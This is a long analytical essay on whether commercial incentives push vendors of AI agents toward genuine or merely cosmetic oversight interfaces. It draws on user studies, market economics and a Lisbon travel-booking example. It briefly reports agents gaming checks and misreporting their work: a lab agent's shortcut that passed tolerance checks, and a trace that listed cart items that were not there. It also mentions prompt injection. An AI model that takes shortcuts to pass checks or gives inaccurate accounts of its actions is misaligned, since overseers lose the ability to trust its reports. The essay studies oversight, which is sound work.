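# Whether commercial pressure will make oversight interfaces for AI agents genuine or cosmetic

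## What an agent oversight interface is and when it gives control

An AI agent is a software system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out through tools, files, websites or accounts. A chatbot that is asked about flights to Lisbon returns text, but an agent can open the airline's website, fill in the form and pay. An agent's oversight interface is the set of screens and controls through which a person sees, approves, limits, stops or reviews what the agent does. The companies that make and sell agents (vendors) supply this interface and say that it keeps the user in charge, and sometimes it does. But a control that works can look identical on a screen to one that only reassures the user, which is a problem for people who buy agents, regulate them or write standards for them.

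Researchers disagree about where ordinary software ends and agents begin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses working criteria to select the 30 products it covers, without settling the question. Each product had to work with little human input, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. In practice, it had to use tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions and be able to write to a computer as well as read from it.

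### From a goal to a payment

Travel is a good running example, and vendors use it themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists planning and booking trips among the uses of the product it announced, which the company has since replaced.

Suppose a user gives an agent the goal "Get me to the Lisbon conference, arriving Tuesday, under €400, with a hotel nearby." A language model interprets the goal and writes a plan to look up the conference in the calendar, search for flights, choose the cheapest that fits, find a hotel and pay with the saved card. Another piece of software, the action layer, carries out the plan by opening pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. The plan changes along the way, for example when the cheap fare sells out and the agent switches to a non-refundable one.

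The user never said how near "nearby" is, whether a 5 a.m. departure is acceptable, or whether a refundable ticket is worth another €20, so the agent decides. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes this as delegating discretion as well as action. It calls the space between what the user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. If the calendar holds two conferences, the agent may plan a good trip to the wrong one. If the plan is right but the airline's form puts the month before the day, the agent may book the wrong date. In either case, the user gets a confirmation email that looks fine.

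Passi and Singh report a case of this kind from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine work. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

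### The parts of the interface

Some parts of an oversight interface are settings that fix limits before the agent starts, such as which websites it may open, which accounts it may use, and how much it may spend. OpenAI's help page for the current tool, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, describes three levels of website access. By default, the agent asks before it opens any new site. The user can instead let software check each address and ask only when something looks unsafe, or can allow all sites, which OpenAI advises against.

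While the agent works, the user may see a trace, a running account of its steps, sometimes on a dashboard. A trace is meant to let someone notice mistakes, such as the agent opening the page for the wrong conference. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one proposed action. OpenAI designed the cloud browser to show one before confirming a booking or making a payment. A stop button halts the run.

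Undo and the audit log are used after the agent has acted. Undo reverses a finished action where possible, which often depends on someone other than the vendor. Stopping the agent, for example, does not get money back from an airline that gives no refunds. An audit log is a stored record of who or what took each action and when. An employer's finance department could use it in March to find out why the firm paid for two hotels in January.

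### What the person needs

Passi and Singh argue that oversight works only when the user has four things. They need to know what the agent can do and where it tends to fail. They need observation, meaning they can see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its result. They need control, such as the power to restrict the agent's tools and data. And they need to be able to intervene before small errors compound.

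Intervention depends on the rest. A traveller who sees "Confirm booking, €392?" can formally intervene, but has no reason to press anything except yes unless they know that agents mix up dates and can see which dates this one entered. Passi and Singh call this sort of oversight nominal. In the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, and at times control, and played down knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. A raw record is no substitute for such an account. In a study Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

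A slightly older list comes from a mixed group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- epistemic access, that is, enough knowledge of the situation in which they must decide;
- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
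- self-control, the ability to settle on a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues adopted the same four in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

The lists overlap considerably. Epistemic access covers what Passi and Singh call knowledge and observation, and causal power covers control and most of intervention. Passi and Singh say more about timing, which matters when software can pay before the user has finished reading, while Sterz and colleagues focus more on the overseer. In their account, self-control fails when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as it might while supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Intentions fail when the overseer has another duty that conflicts with oversight,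 such as a recruiter who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the ranking. Our traveller has a similar conflict, because they have to check the booking but also want it finished quickly.

Vendors cannot build people's attention or motive into an interface, but they can reduce attention, for instance by asking for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Passi and Singh look to employers for part of what vendors cannot supply, and ask them to provide time, training and authority.

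### Genuine and cosmetic

Both lists help explain why oversight works or fails. They are less useful to a buyer assessing an interface, because nearly every item is a matter of degree and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not say how much is enough. Outcomes are easier to check. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

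An oversight interface is genuine if people catch, stop or undo more of an agent's harmful actions with it than they would without it. It is cosmetic if it raises people's confidence without helping them do this.

Suppose an agent picks a return flight one day too late for each of 100 travellers (the numbers are invented). With no prompt, 10 of them notice in time, perhaps from the airline's email. If a prompt shows the price and a button, 11 notice, but many more than before say that they feel in charge, so the prompt is cosmetic. If the prompt instead shows the dates the traveller asked for beside the dates on the ticket, 60 notice. That prompt is genuine, but it may not be adequate, because 40 people still end up with the wrong flight.

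The terms "genuine" and "cosmetic" do not cover every case. A log that nobody opens or relies on is useless, but it is neither genuine nor cosmetic. An interface might also slightly increase the number of problems people catch while making them much more confident. It would be genuine by this definition, but a buyer should still worry about it.

In practice, people can be confident in their oversight and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes silently defective in a way that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that produced no evidence either way. The paper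 therefore distinguishes perceived oversight (feeling vigilant), behavioural oversight (doing things that look like checking) and effective oversight. A satisfaction survey measures the feeling and a count of clicks measures the behaviour, so a buyer can't learn from either whether people catch errors. This is a small study of one kind of work, and a wrong date may be easier to spot than a flaw in code. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly reports that a new interface raised confidence with no meaningful effect on accuracy.

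### Cosmetic without deceit

This can happen even when a vendor doesn't intend to mislead anyone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Believing that there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that were still running. According to Elish, the engineers had designed an automated plant with limited human oversight, and its control room did not adequately represent the plant's physical state.

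Agent interfaces can go wrong in the same way. Passi and Singh observe that many designs start from what the system can easily display, and a plan is easy to display. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do. But a plan can become inaccurate, as the Lisbon agent's did when the cheap fare sold out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out a different weakness in raw traces, which list events in order without organising them around what the user delegated, so the user has to piece together what happened.

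A control can also fail because it malfunctions. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes something close to this. The cloud browser sometimes asked the reviewer to take over by hand, but the screen had frozen or the login panel never appeared, although taking over worked on an iPhone.

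An interface can also be genuine in one part and cosmetic in another, so each part has to be judged separately. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to ask before making a purchase, and for a traveller that prompt may well have been genuine. But *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for the product, states that business customers' compliance logs would include the conversation with the agent but not its individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer. An employer looking into a bad booking would find what the employee asked for but no record of what the agent clicked. Whether a part is genuine also depends partly on what people believe it does. OpenAI disclosed the gap to anyone who read the page, but a buyer who saw only the words "compliance logs" on a feature list might have assumed that the logs covered the agent's actions.

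### What "always in control" would take

OpenAI's 2025 announcement told users "you're always in control". Its grounds were that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop it at any point. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the French company's guide to its own agent, promises much the same: nothing important happens in a connected tool unless the user signs off. For OpenAI's sentence to be true of the Lisbon trip, quite a lot would have to hold:

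- The agent recognises every consequential action as consequential. OpenAI trained the model to ask, which makes asking likely but not certain.
- The prompt describes what the agent will really do, including the details most likely to be wrong.
- Nothing harmful happens between prompts. A web page can carry hidden instructions from an attacker (a prompt injection), and an agent that follows them could leak private data without buying anything.
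- Someone is watching, or the unwatched steps are harmless. The cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.
- Stop and takeover work when the user reaches for them, and early enough to prevent the payment.
- The user is paying attention and can tell a good booking from a bad one.
- Somebody can reverse whatever slips through.

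"Always" is a strong word, since OpenAI concedes in its announcement that the agent can make mistakes and says it will keep adjusting how much oversight it requires from the user. A more modest claim, that the user will normally get a chance to refuse a payment, would be much easier to defend.

### Whose control

Speaking only of "the user" also obscures differences of interest. When an agent arranges a business trip, at least four parties are involved. The vendor makes and sells the agent. The deployer, here the traveller's employer, puts it to work and is responsible for its use. The user is the traveller. The agent also affects outsiders, such as a hotel holding two rooms for one guest, or a colleague whose passport number the agent typed into the wrong site.

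More control for one party can mean less for another. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user's own permission settings do not override workspace policies, so the employer has final control. When someone uses an agent for a private holiday, there is no deployer, and the traveller is the only overseer. Langer and colleagues note, however, that the EU's AI Act does not require private end-users to oversee anything. In either case, outsiders have no oversight interface. They may not know that they are dealing with software, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

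The parties also differ in who takes the blame. Elish calls the risk to the user the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by putting responsibility for a failure on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. Within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. Passi and Singh see the same danger for people who supervise agents. An employee who presses "Confirm" on a prompt that leaves out the dates has approved a mistake they had no real chance to catch.

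## What vendors gain from real control and from the appearance of it

A vendor can make money from an approval prompt whether or not it catches wrong dates. Someone judging an interface will rarely have time to test every part, so it helps to work out beforehand where the vendor had a reason to build real control and where the appearance of control would have been just as profitable. This is only a forecast, since a vendor with poor incentives may still employ conscientious engineers.

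### What buyers cannot see

The vendor of the Lisbon agent can find out how often travellers notice a wrong date on its confirmation prompt. The buyer sees only the prompt, next to a rival's prompt with the same button. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens to a market where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applied the argument to computer security in 2001.

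Anderson's example has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only lemons come to market, and once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000.

In software, the same pressure affects what vendors build. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would pay €30 a month per employee for an agent whose prompts catch errors and €20 for one whose prompts do nothing. It can't tell them apart, so it offers €25 for either. If effective prompts cost the vendor an extra €8, it loses €8 by building them, because the offer stays at €25. The vendor leaves them out, even though they are worth €10 to the company and both sides could have gained.

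Anderson adds that the people who evaluate a product often don't suffer when it fails. Managers buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers because that choice is least likely to get them fired. An IT department that picks a famous company's travel agent is fairly safe, even if employees keep arriving on the wrong day.

The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the lemons argument requires an informed seller, and suggests that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers. It cites research by the consultancy Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This is better evidence that buyers of controls are ignorant than that sellers are. Still, the objection is plausible for vendors of agents. They can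 count clicks on "Confirm" automatically, but they learn their catch rate (the share of faults that reviewers stop) only if somebody inserts known errors and counts how many get through.

The remedy depends on whether the vendor knows its catch rate. If it does, a buyer can demand the figure or a guarantee. If the vendor has never measured the rate, it has nothing to disclose until somebody runs the test.

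### What the appearance of control is worth

So far, the cosmetic interface has only sold for the same price as the real one. Several experiments suggest that looking controllable also attracts additional business. None of them involved AI agents, so they can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

The largest study looked at advertising on Facebook. A charity that pays for girls' schooling in East Africa was testing ads on graduates of 20 colleges and fans of 19 celebrities. One version named the college or celebrity, and the other used generic wording for the same people. Partway through, in May 2010, Facebook introduced simpler privacy settings. *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) found that users then became nearly twice as likely to click on the personalised ads, while the generic ones did no better than before. Yet Facebook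 had not changed how advertisers used people's data, and it told its advertisers so by email.

The new controls were real, letting users hide their list of friends and shut out third-party applications with a single click. They didn't govern the ads, but they seem to have reassured users about the ads anyway. Facebook stood to gain directly, since the charity paid for its ads by the click and the price of a click barely changed.

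Tucker's study has limits. The ads reached 1.2 million users but drew only 1,995 clicks. The charity randomised only the wording of the ads, while the new settings reached everyone amid a burst of press coverage. Tucker still found the effect after adjusting for news stories and web searches, but acknowledges that it includes any general rise in trust in the company. Facebook's own *Personalized Advertising and Privacy Are Not at Odds* (2020) argues that the right controls can preserve the value of personalised advertising.

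People who feel in control may also hand over more personal information. In the first experiment in Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein's *Misplaced Confidences*, 132 students answered questions for a profile on a new campus website. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group had less control over publication but also less exposure. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, against 80.8% in the first group. Part of the gap may be because they saw less point in typing answers that might go unread. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the gap was larger for intrusive questions than for harmless ones, and their answers to open-ended questions were about as long as the other group's.

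The third experiment, which looks more like a permission screen, gave 134 students a survey about things like stealing, lying and taking drugs. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. Other students could decide separately whether to allow publication. Every student who got a single tick-box covering the whole survey ticked it. Some of them could also choose whether to release their gender, age and country of birth. All who had this choice released all three, which made them much easier to identify.

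For an agent vendor, the equivalent would be users who connect more accounts and grant wider permissions because the settings page looks thorough. This would be good for the vendor's business, but it could leave users worse off than they would be with no settings page, since they would have exposed more of their data to the agent's mistakes.

The closest analogue to an agent's trace comes from flight search. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) showed that people can prefer a slow website that displays its work to an instant one with identical results. In one experiment, 118 people tried two mock travel sites, one instant and one slow. When the slow site displayed a running list of what it was searching, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

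In another of their experiments, the site searched either 3 or 36 sources. Participants valued the service more when they could watch the search, but the number of sources had no significant effect. When the two searches were analyzed separately, the benefit of watching was statistically clear only for the 36-source search. An agent that shows its steps as it works may therefore seem more valuable even to a user who checks none of them.

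Buell and Norton found an exception with a mock dating site. People who saw an unattractive match after a 15-second search that displayed its work rated the service 2.47 out of 7, compared with 3.24 when a similar match appeared instantly. So a vendor can lose by showing effort if the result is visibly poor, but some errors, such as a ticket for the wrong day, aren't visible until somebody reads the date.

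Showing work can also improve it. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) report in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* that letting customers and food-service workers see each other raised the quality and efficiency of the service. Those gains came through human workers, so an agent vendor would get something similar only if letting customers see the agent's steps led its engineers to fix them.

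Even an explanation with no content may reassure people. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad, using an app that recommended salad for lunch. The app gave ten people no explanations, and none of them chose the salad. It gave another ten empty explanations, such as a request for age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account", and four chose it. Four of the ten who got real explanations also chose it. Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the second and ten in the third.

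This is weak evidence at most, because each group had only ten people. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, reports an experiment that points the other way. People guessed whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser, and those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI less often than those who saw none.

The evidence that dummy settings please users has also weakened. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) reported that people liked a social media feed more when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect.

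A vendor therefore can't count on gaining from a fake slider. Tucker's result, the most commercially direct one here, came from controls that worked but governed something other than the ads. Anyone judging these interfaces should perhaps worry more about working controls in places where little goes wrong than about buttons connected to nothing.

### What pushes a vendor towards real control

Real control pays when customers can recognise it. A bank can have its staff use an agent on a hundred invoices, ten of them deliberately wrong, and count what they catch. A tourist can't do this. Anderson makes a similar point about the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating secure computer systems, whose virtue was that the government carried out the evaluations it relied on. (Later schemes had the vendor pay the evaluator, which causes trouble of its own.)

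Liability can help even where customers can't judge quality. Anderson compares how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, so it had a motive to protect its systems. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

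The countries compared here differ in other ways, and Anderson's paper gives no fraud figures. But the comparison is closely relevant to AI agents, because a traveller who says "I never agreed to that hotel" is in the same position as the British customer if the only record belongs to the vendor and shows a click on "Confirm".

With agents, liability may also stop at the deployer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information that its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. Such a ruling gives an airline good reason to care what its software tells people, but the software's supplier shares that reason only if the contract makes the supplier bear the cost.

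Insurers also pay for failures, and could apply pressure through their premiums. Anderson mentions laboratories where the insurance industry tests equipment for its member companies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from business policies. An exclusion doesn't favour a good interface over a bad one, but it leaves the deployer with the loss, which may make the deployer keener to test. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company took the opposite course in 2025, combining insurance for agents with a standard and audits. There is little public evidence that any insurer charges less for an interface with a higher catch rate.

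Bad publicity can also push vendors to give users real control, but its effect is uneven. Before Facebook simplified its settings in 2010, journalists had pointed out that users faced 50 settings with more than 170 options, and ten privacy groups had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Facebook fixed much of what they had complained about, but left ad targeting alone. Similarly, an agent vendor whose product makes an embarrassing purchase will probably start asking users to confirm purchases, but it may not improve its logs.

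Competition produces real control most readily when a rival bears the cost. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required iPhone apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds an identifier that advertisers rely on, so the prompt has a real effect. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues found in 2022, however, that some apps could still recognise devices by other means. Much of the cost fell on companies that depend on advertising. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors in February 2022 that it expected the change to reduce its revenue by about $10 billion that year. Apple earns most of its money from other sources and could advertise its phones as private. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had implemented the system, partly because it treated its own apps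 and other companies' apps unequally.

A company that makes both an operating system and an agent may be willing to build strict controls over other companies' agents, but it may not be equally strict with its own.

### When real control pays

These pressures fit into a simple inequality. Take a vendor that already has a cosmetic interface and enjoys whatever trust and sales it brings. Replacing it with a real one pays if

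v + r·p·L > c + f

where, over a year:

- v is the extra profit from buyers who can tell the difference;
- r is the number of failures that real control avoids;
- p is the chance that any one of these failures would have been charged to the vendor;
- L is what such a failure costs the vendor when it is;
- c is the cost of building and running the real control;
- f is the profit lost to friction, such as users who leave because the agent keeps interrupting them.

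The table compares a travel app for consumers with a supplier whose agent handles payments for banks. All the figures are invented.

| | Consumer travel app | Bank's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| v | $200,000 | $2 million |
| r | 20,000 bad bookings | 4 bad payment runs |
| p | 2% | 50% |
| L | $300 | $2 million |
| r·p·L | $120,000 | $4 million |
| **v + r·p·L** | **$320,000** | **$6 million** |
| c | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
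| f | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| **c + f** | **$4 million** | **$3 million** |

If only profit counts, the supplier should build real control and the app's vendor should not. Yet if each of the app's bad bookings costs somebody $300, real control would prevent $6 million of losses for $4 million. It would be unprofitable for the vendor because the vendor bears only 2% of those losses, while travellers, card companies and hotels bear the rest. With the other figures unchanged, the vendor's share, p, would have to exceed about 63% for real control to pay. Removing the friction wouldn't be enough by itself, because the vendor's $320,000 benefit doesn't cover even the cost of building the control.

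A cap on liability could remove most of the supplier's reason to get the interface right, even if the bank keeps the same staff and the same ability to test. Suppose the supplier's lawyers negotiate a cap of $250,000 per failure. Then r·p·L falls from $4 million to $500,000, the left-hand side comes to $2.5 million, and real control no longer pays.

Vendors won't know these numbers precisely, and some of the terms affect one another. If a convincing interface leads people to delegate more, as the disclosure experiments might suggest, part of r disappears because more actions can go wrong. Friction can be negative, since a few well-chosen prompts may annoy people less than a stream of pointless ones. The term c should include the cost of delay. Anderson argues that where early leaders tend to win the whole market, it is perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version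 3".

The vendor can also influence p. Anderson notes that digital signature laws moved the risk of forgery from the bank that relied on a signature to the person who had supposedly signed. An approval prompt could similarly move risk from an agent vendor to the user. If a court or a customer service desk treats the click as the user's decision, the prompt lowers p even when nobody reads it, which reduces the vendor's return on building a better one.

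### Compliance without calculation

The analysis so far assumes that vendors calculate what they stand to gain. The late sociologist Lauren Edelman's account of how organisations end up with hollow safeguards doesn't need that assumption. She studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without specifying how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread among firms as good practice. In time, she argued, judges came to treat the existence of these measures as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they had changed who got hired or promoted. She called this symbolic compliance, and set out the argument at length in *Working Law* (2016).

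The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the idea to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). In his account, technology companies meet vague legal duties with privacy officers, impact assessments, training and paper trails, which can become substitutes for protecting people's data. Much the same could happen with human oversight of agents. A compliance team might ask for an approval step and a log, a product team might add them, and an auditor might confirm that they exist, all without anyone checking whether the traveller notices the wrong date.

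Critics reply that structures that start as symbols may come to have real effects. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that measures making particular people responsible for diversity, such as committees and dedicated staff, were followed by broader gains for women and Black employees in management than diversity training was. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reported that privacy officers in the United States and Germany had gained real influence inside their companies, partly because of the same legal vagueness that worried Edelman. Edelman herself accepted that symbolic structures sometimes bring real change.

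The critics seem right that a feature won't necessarily fail because it began as a compliance exercise. But the diversity study could separate useful measures from weak ones only because it had data on who became a manager. The equivalent for agent interfaces would be data on what reviewers catch, which the compliance routine can leave out.

### Mapping one vendor

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's employer is considering an agent and has a week to examine it. The contract shows who pays for a bad booking and up to what limit, which gives a rough idea of p and L. The vendor's sales staff can say whether any customer has tested the prompts with deliberate errors before signing. If none has, v is probably small. The employer can also ask what the product team's targets are. A team whose target is the share of tasks completed without interruption will see every added prompt as a loss.

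The answers will differ between parts of the same interface. A purchase that the traveller never approved shows up on a card statement and leads to a complaint, so the vendor has some reason to make sure the payment prompt appears. It has less reason to make sure the prompt shows the right details, because a traveller who approved the wrong date is likely to blame themselves. The vendor has the least reason to make the trace useful for finding mistakes, because the trace makes the product look hard-working either way, and an error that nobody notices does the vendor no harm. If the employer has only a week, it should test the trace first.

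## Checking whether a dashboard helps people find errors

A planted-fault test is the way to check whether a trace helps people find errors. The tester inserts a known error and counts how many people notice it. Privacy dashboards, the pages where internet companies list the data they hold about a user, provide some earlier evidence of what happens when people look through such a record.

### What privacy dashboards left out

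Google's My Activity page, launched in 2016, lists a user's searches, videos and map lookups, and lets the user delete entries or turn off collection. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) had 153 people rate how much Google's data collection concerned them and how often they benefited from it. Participants then explored their own My Activity page for two minutes, answered questions about nine of their past activities, some of them 18 months old, and repeated the ratings.

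Many participants said they were surprised by how much Google had recorded and in what detail. Yet their concern fell significantly, and they saw more benefit in the data collection than before. Only 25% planned to use Google's products differently. 37% said they would not change any settings, and another 26% were unsure.

The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the page, so repetition alone may explain some of the change. The people most concerned at the start were the most likely to become less concerned, but extreme first answers tend to move towards the middle anyway. About two thirds of the 447 people who qualified never completed the main study, which required a browser extension that analysed their Google activity, and the wariest people may well have stayed away.

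Even if the page did reduce concern, people weren't necessarily wrong to relax. Someone can look through three years of map searches and reasonably decide they are dull. To call the reassurance false, a researcher has to know what the page leaves out. In two studies of advertising, researchers could tell what was left out because they had created the underlying facts themselves.

Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta published *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* in 2015. Their software ran 17,370 simulated users, who between them received more than 600,000 ads. In one experiment, simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, and Google then showed them different ads, including some for a rehabilitation centre. But Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see the interests Google had inferred about them, did not change. Anyone who checked it would have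 found nothing to object to. (Whether the settings on such pages do what they promise is a separate question.)

Athanasios Andreou and colleagues examined Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations in 2018. They collected explanations from 35 volunteers through a browser extension and also ran their own ads, so they knew exactly whom those ads targeted. Apart from basics such as age and location, Facebook's explanation listed at most one of the traits the advertiser had chosen, which seemed to be the most common one. An advertiser could therefore target people who had a rare, sensitive interest and used a mobile phone, and the explanation would accurately list the phone but omit the interest, which is what someone worried about the targeting would need to know.

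Adding information doesn't necessarily fix this. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2024) asked people to link their own activities to advertising interests. Participants' concern stayed about the same after this exercise, but dropped when they saw the labels Google had actually assigned them, which looked generic. Drawing attention to sensitive items may work better. *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control* covers data from Google's voice assistant. Participants felt uncomfortable sharing 17.7% of the items Google had collected, yet the My Activity dashboard did not help long-time users manage their data effectively. Showing people even one sensitive item made a dashboard significantly more usable.

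### Missed errors in an agent's trace

Magentic-UI is a research agent from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and handle files. It displays its plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, reports three studies of whether people could find mistakes using this display or alternatives. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

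The researchers began by watching people use the agent. Participants ran three jobs at once: putting a pizza in an online cart, listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

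In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading a log carefully doesn't help when the log itself is wrong. Other participants had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official site, and said "I'm just gonna trust it".

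Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification.

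Those percentages are a rough guide at best, because each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, and some tasks may have been easier. The participants' written responses are perhaps more informative. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. A plan for booking a flight looks just as reasonable when the agent has entered the wrong date.

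Participants also ranked the summaries against the full trace. On average they liked the full trace least, but those who also ranked the options by usefulness for checking an answer put it first. A vendor who asked only which display customers preferred would have dropped the one ranked best for checking answers.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the final study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

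| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when a wrong answer was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence in right answers accepted (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers accepted (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports overall accuracy of 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. The counts in the table follow from those figures and the paper's other averages. By these counts, people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one, which accounts for the entire gain. They caught the same number of errors with both displays.

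The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. The effect on the time people took when they correctly spotted an error was -0.65, meaning they were faster with the new display. The effect on their confidence when they missed an error was 0.85, meaning they were more confident with the new display.

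The most worrying result is that people using the new display were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. With the original display, they were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a manager could have caught some errors by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. That method would no longer work with the new display.

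The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Some participants distrusted the ticks, but others found the requirements and assumptions persuasive because they sounded reasonable.

The new display therefore looks cosmetic, although it did save time. A deployer might reasonably want it for that, provided nobody took the reviewers' confidence as evidence of accuracy. But the study may have underestimated how much the display helps. Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference between the two versions. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use.

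### Where checking breaks down

A wrong answer can also get past people who do check. In their programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants in the instructions that the automated checks covered only basic functions. The silent defects passed those checks, and participants fixed 28 of the 71. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

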